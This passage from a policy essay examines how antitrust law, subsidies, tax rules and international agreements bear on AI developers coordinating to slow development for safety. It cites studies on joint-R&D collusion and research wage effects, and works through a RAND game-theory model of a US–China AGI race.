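The possible damages are still large enough to worry a company. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable. Their loss is $120 million a year, or $360 million when tripled. Defending even a weak case also costs money, and plaintiffs can demand internal messages that companies would rather keep private.

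Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior American official was more open and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. By October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, where a "moat" is a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

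Suspicion of a joint slowdown is reasonable, because the leading developers can keep their positions while spending less on research. But their motives do not determine whether a slowdown would benefit the public, and a developer could want both safety and less competitive pressure.

### The case for an exemption

Only legislation can protect developers from everyone who might sue them. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but customers and states still could. The Schiff–Banks bill would apply in private lawsuits, and the definition it borrows from the 2015 law also covers state competition laws to some extent.

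Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because it would stop legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate work on AI security. The history of cybersecurity gives this argument some support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Congress passed its exemption the following year anyway, partly because companies feared liability.

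An exemption from competition law is most useful for an agreement to slow AI development, where the legal risk is greatest. But a mistake there would also harm customers the most, because developers could use the exemption to avoid competing.

### The case for official guidance

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition-law experts whether a safety agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several feared that Congress would write a rule that was too rigid or too political. Officials can revise guidance more easily when the technology changes.

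Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In July 2020 the department let six drug companies exchange information about manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 antibody treatments, but not about prices. AI developers could ask for a similar letter about joint tests. Some of the Chamber's experts recommended this, although one asked for prompt answers and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the reviews well.

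In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a pause by its effects. That would help developers plan, but a court could still disagree with the agencies.

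### The case for relying on existing law

Developers can already do a lot together without a new exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave them more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Sharing test results and doing joint research carry a modest legal risk, especially under the 1984 Act. If developers still don't do these things, the law is probably not their main obstacle.

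Existing law also protects the public from companies that use safety as a pretext. In 1980 an American fire-safety association voted on whether to allow plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A producer of plastic pipes sued Allied Tube, the largest of those makers, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against it. Large AI developers could similarly write safety rules that a smaller rival cannot afford to follow.

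One member of the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption from competition law and preferred regulation in advance, because developers had shown that they lack the right incentives. Existing competition law cannot create those incentives, so keeping it unchanged is a poor response to a race between developers unless the government takes other measures too.

### The case for government supervision

There is a good argument that a public official should decide how far developers can limit competition. An official does not profit from a slowdown and can refuse restrictions that have little to do with safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

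The federal government has supervised cooperation between competitors before. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement under the Defense Production Act that let suppliers of medical goods plan together during the pandemic. The Act gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if they follow the agreement and its rules. Federal officials run the meetings, which makes it harder for companies to discuss prices privately.

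*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states could also let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal competition law. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has allowed states to replace competition with regulation. To shield private companies from federal competition law, a state must clearly adopt such a policy and actively supervise the companies' conduct.

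The state must actually carry out that supervision. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt a North Carolina dental board from antitrust law. The board was run mostly by practising dentists and had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. A state AI board run mostly by developers' employees would have the same problem. The state would need independent staff who understood the technology well enough to reject a bad agreement.

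In principle, Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their systems reach specified capabilities. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its rivals. It also has less need to trust them, because they must all follow the same rule.

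## How incentives to collaborate can distort markets

Firms that work together on one thing may stop competing on others. A government that pays AI developers to cooperate runs that risk. The payments can also protect the largest developers from newcomers, raise researchers' pay without producing much more research, or push research into other countries.

### Research partners that stop competing

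A joint research project gives rivals regular meetings, where they might agree on prices or output. Partners that use the same methods end up with similar costs, which makes it easier to agree on a price. If they own something valuable together, each can threaten to end the project when another cuts its prices, which can make the agreement easier to keep.

Prices and costs are often secret, so economists look for indirect signs of collusion. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) uses market shares. If joint research lowers the partners' costs, they sell more and take customers from other firms. If they collude, they restrict output to raise prices, and other firms gain customers. A fall in the partners' market share therefore suggests that collusion outweighs any gain in efficiency.

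Suppose six identical firms make a product for $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus their total output. When they compete, the price is about $49. If five of them limit their output together, the price rises to $60 and their combined market share falls from 83% to 50%, but their profits rise by 9%. If only two of the six did this, their profits would fall, because the other four would take most of the sales they gave up. In this example, collusion is profitable only if it covers most of the industry.

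Duso and colleagues applied the test to 785 research ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act between 1985 and 1999. They matched about 1,000 member companies to financial records and compared them with non-member companies in the same industries. They controlled for each company's earlier market share, its research spending and lasting differences between companies.

Members of joint R&D ventures without direct competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. Ventures between competitors had no clear effect on average. But companies that met a large part of their competition through several ventures lost 2.8 points, from an average share of about 16%. Difficulty managing large groups probably doesn't explain this loss, because companies in large networks of non-competitors gained market share. The published version, *Collusion Through Joint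 R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014), also concludes that large networks of competitors encourage collusion and harm consumers.

The 2010 version puts the danger point at about 18% of a company's direct competitors. A frontier developer with four direct competitors would pass that point by working with one of them. The figure comes from industries that typically had dozens of companies, so it's a poor guide to a market with five. The test would also work less well for a consortium that published its results, because other companies' costs would fall too, and the members might gain no market share even if their research succeeded.

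### Fewer ventures after an amnesty for cartels

In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky looked instead at companies' decisions to join research ventures. In 1993 the Justice Department expanded its amnesty for price-fixing so that the first company to confess, along with its executives, automatically escaped criminal charges if no investigation had begun. Amnesty applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

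Collusion became riskier, because any member of a cartel might confess first, but joint research was as useful as before. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should have made no difference. Sovinsky found that the policy reduced the probability of joining a venture by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. The estimates depend heavily on how one defines each market, and those for telecommunications range from 20% to 94%.

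The Act's extension to joint production in the same year cannot explain the fall, because it should have encouraged more ventures. But tougher enforcement may also have deterred honest companies by making any regular meeting with rivals look dangerous. Sovinsky did not observe prices and describes the results only as consistent with collusion.

Some research partners have fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron, which had conspired with them, sought amnesty and paid no criminal fine. The companies had taken part in research ventures, including SEMATECH, though this does not prove that they made their agreement there.

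### Keeping a safety project from becoming a cartel

Developers could send only safety staff who have no say over prices or release dates. An official could attend the meetings, and an outside body could collect sensitive figures and pass on only the totals.

The project should also leave each developer's capability research separate. The American guidelines withdrawn in 2024 normally accepted joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Among five frontier developers, a project between two would meet that test, but one that included all five would not. If all five shared only safety research, they could still compete on capabilities. An agreement on pace cannot leave capability research separate, because its purpose is to limit that research.

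A government could also use its subsidies to strengthen the amnesty. Suppose each developer in a partnership has received $50 million in bonuses for joint research and must repay them if it is found to have colluded with its partners. Letting the first developer to confess keep its bonuses would give each one another $50 million incentive to confess before the others.

### Rules and subsidies that favour large developers

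Audits, reports and legal advice can cost a small developer almost as much as they cost a large one. An annual bill of $20 million is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $200 million. Subsidies can also favour large companies, for instance if only profitable ones can use a tax credit or if a consortium charges high minimum dues.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, argued in a blog post responding to Amodei's September essay that the calls for safety looked like a disguised scheme against competition. He said it would let "market-dominant" labs "define the rules and safety standards" for the whole industry (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Mills also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards body, and that critics feared it would exclude smaller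 companies and developers of open-source models. Cohere has a commercial interest in opposing rules written by its competitors, but it could still be right about their effect.

European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. In a 2023 study, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined the outside technology suppliers that websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising.

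Collaboration can also help newcomers. If a safety method costs $20 million to develop and its owners publish it, a small developer saves a much larger share of its budget than a large one. This benefit depends on newcomers being able to join the consortium, see its results as early as the founders do and vote on its standards. Dues could be a fixed percentage of revenue, with no minimum.

Exempting small companies from safety rules would lower their costs, but as training becomes cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model. Basing the exemption on what a model can do, instead of on company size, would still exempt most newcomers while covering any that built such a model. If an agreed pace of development applied only to the most capable models, it could even help smaller developers, because they could catch up while the leaders waited.

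### Competition among the companies that buy AI

Protecting large companies from competition could reduce safety spending as well as raise prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that sells access to its language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer and the agencies can each pay for more safety training. The developer's training benefits every agency, but an agency's training benefits only that agency.

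Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. If the agencies set their safety budgets together, they would ignore this advantage, since one agency's gain is partly another's loss. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint budgets reduced research for the same reason when spillovers were low.

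Tsoy's formulas can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents. As long as the agencies pay for some of the training themselves, two competing agencies each end up with 15% more training than is optimal for the industry, and five agencies each end up with 53% more.

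More competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces each agency's sales and profits. With five agencies, each ends up with 17% less safety training than with two. If there are enough customers, the developer may take over all the training, and total training then rises with each new customer.

The developer may still spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of what its training is worth to the agencies. A subsidy could correct this. But if the agencies also pay for training, a subsidy to the developer only replaces some of their spending, so the government has to subsidise the agencies to raise total spending.

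In Tsoy's model, buyers of AI have a reason to care about safety, so the model supports keeping their markets competitive. It leaves out catastrophic risks and has only one developer, so it cannot show whether rivalry between frontier developers makes AI safer.

### Subsidies that raise researchers' pay

Most research money goes on salaries, and new researchers take years to train. If a subsidy leads all developers to hire at once, they may mainly bid up researchers' wages.

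Suppose developers employ 1,000 safety researchers at $500,000 each, and a subsidy raises their combined budget from $500 million to $625 million. If they can find only 100 more researchers, average pay rises to $568,000. Spending rises by 25%, but the number of researchers rises by only 10%.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, measured this effect with American wage data. Government research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Companies that received no government money also had to pay the higher wages, which crowded out some of their own research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high. On that basis, GAO's top estimate for the early research credit would fall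 from 36 cents of research for each dollar of lost tax to between 24 and 28 cents.

Tax incentives can have a similar effect. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) studied Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004. When the share of a researcher's wage that the tax scheme covered rose by 10%, pay rose by about 2%.

Neither study covers AI, but leading AI researchers are very scarce. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In such a market, a safety subsidy could quickly turn into higher pay for researchers.

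Higher pay for safety work could still do some good by attracting engineers from capability research and encouraging more students to enter the field. A credit that covered both kinds of research would not attract these engineers. A government could reduce the pressure on wages by first paying to train new researchers and then increasing its subsidy gradually.

### When AI agents do the research

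Goolsbee's argument depends on salaries being the main cost of research and on the supply of researchers growing slowly. Both become less true as AI agents do more of the work. A developer with enough compute can immediately run a thousand more copies of an agent, so a subsidy might fund more additional research than it did in 1998.

Chips are scarce in the short run. If the supply of compute cannot grow quickly, subsidies for automated research could raise its price, and chip makers and cloud companies would receive much of the money.

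People still have to choose the questions and check the agents' answers. If each person supervises more agents, good supervisors become more valuable, and their pay could rise faster than before. A subsidy for agents alone could then produce a backlog of unchecked results. Governments would do better to pay for checking as well, for example by funding independent teams to repeat important experiments.

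### Research that moves to the highest bidder

By 2006, 32 American states offered research tax credits on top of the federal one. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* used data from 1981 to 2004 to compare how companies' research in a state responded to the tax treatment of research there and in other states. In the long run, raising a state's effective credit by one percentage point increased research there by 3% to 4%. Research in other states fell by the same percentage, so the national total hardly changed.

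A state that measured only its own research would have considered its credit a success. Estimates of how much research other states lost vary considerably by method, but Wilson found no clear effect on the national total with any of the methods. The study does not measure movement between countries, though Wilson thought large multinational companies could probably move research fairly easily.

The location of safety research matters less if developers publish the results. If a British tax credit drew a safety team from California to London, American developers could still use the team's findings. The British government would have paid for research that would have happened anyway, but nobody would be less safe. A tax that pushed capability research abroad would be worse, because the danger would remain and the government would lose some of its ability to inspect the work.

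Governments can also bid against each other. Suppose a new laboratory would bring $30 million in benefits to whichever of two countries it opened in, and would open in one of them even without a subsidy. Each government has reason to keep raising its offer until it reaches $30 million. The company then receives the whole benefit, and neither country gains. The EU's limits on state aid restrain such bidding among its members, but the United States and China face no similar limits.

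### The global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than that in a country, a government can charge a top-up tax, so how much of a research credit the group keeps depends on the credit's design.

An ordinary credit counts as a reduction in tax, while a refundable credit counts as income if the government must pay it within four years. In the table, a developer receives a $50 million credit and earns $1 billion in a country that taxes profits at 15%. The example ignores a deduction for wages and equipment that would reduce the top-up tax.

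| | Ordinary credit | Refundable credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that counts | $100 million | $150 million |
| Income that counts | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| Effective tax rate | 10% | 14.3% |
| Top-up tax | $50 million | $7.5 million |
| What the developer keeps of the credit | Nothing | $42.5 million |

The minimum tax limits governments' ability to compete by lowering tax rates, but they can still compete by offering refundable credits. Ireland changed its research credit to meet the tax's test for refundable credits, and Singapore introduced a refundable credit for new investment.

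In January 2026 the countries participating in the minimum tax agreed to exempt groups with American parents from its main cross-border charges, though a country can still apply its own minimum tax to the profits those groups earn there. They also agreed to treat some ordinary credits more favourably if companies earn them through actual spending or production. The minimum tax would now do little to reduce the value of an American safety credit for an American developer, but it could still affect the developer's credits in other countries.

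### The race between the United States and China

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries such as the United States and China. Each government chooses whether to accelerate AGI development or keep to a slower baseline. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger.

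Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left-hand side is 24. The table shows what each country can expect at two levels of danger.

| | If *c* is 15 | If *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| A country accelerates alone | 69 | 54 |
| A country keeps to the baseline alone | 21 | 6 |
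| Both accelerate | 45 | 30 |

When *c* is 15, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off at the baseline. When *c* is 30, neither wants to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back. But a country still needs to be at least 80% sure (24 divided by 30) that the other will hold back before it does the same, because it would lose so much by holding back alone.

The real countries differ more than those in the model, where Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards and that each controls the pace of its companies. They note that China may care more about using AI widely than about building it first, which would change its payoffs.

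Distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, also changes the payoffs. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models, and American officials have since accused other Chinese companies of doing the same. Distillation reduces the disadvantage of coming second, which raises *B*. If *B* rose from 20 to 60 in the example, the left-hand side would fall to 12. With *c* at 15, restraint by both countries would become stable. Preventing distillation could therefore strengthen the motive to race, although copied models may lack the original's safeguards. Distillation also weakens the argument that an American slowdown would give China the lead, because developers that copied American models would have less to copy.

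### Border charges and conditional agreements

A country that taxes its own developers can also charge foreign developers that sell there. The EU similarly charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge applies to imports since January 2026, but importers do not start paying until 2027.

A border charge on AI services could likewise match a domestic charge on compute used for capability research. Customs officials could not see how a foreign developer had used its compute, but a developer that refused an audit could be charged for an assumed amount, as Swedish plants without emissions meters were. The charge would miss models that people can download for free, since there is no sale to tax. It would also give a foreign developer little reason to slow down if most of its customers were outside the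 country imposing the charge.

In the RAND example with *c* at 15, a penalty above 9 for accelerating would make restraint stable as long as each country expected the other to show restraint. The penalty would have to exceed 24 to make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did. Charges on a few foreign AI services are unlikely to amount to that large a penalty for a government that sees AGI as a source of military power.

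Under a conditional agreement, by contrast, no country has to act alone. Each could pass a charge or limit on capability research that took effect only when the others had done the same. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so it combined both approaches. An AI agreement might need only a few members, but one that left out either the United States or China would not reassure the other.

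Each country may still be tempted to secretly break an agreement once it is in force. Abraham and colleagues show that the threat of a renewed race can prevent this if the countries choose repeatedly. The threat is weaker when AGI may arrive before the other country can respond. Suppose *c* is 15 and, in each year without AGI, each country also earns 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate, and 4 if it accelerates alone. The threat then works only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below about 62%. If the chance were 70%, yearly inspections would be too infrequent, but inspections every six months would be enough because the chance of AGI arriving between two of them would be about 45%.
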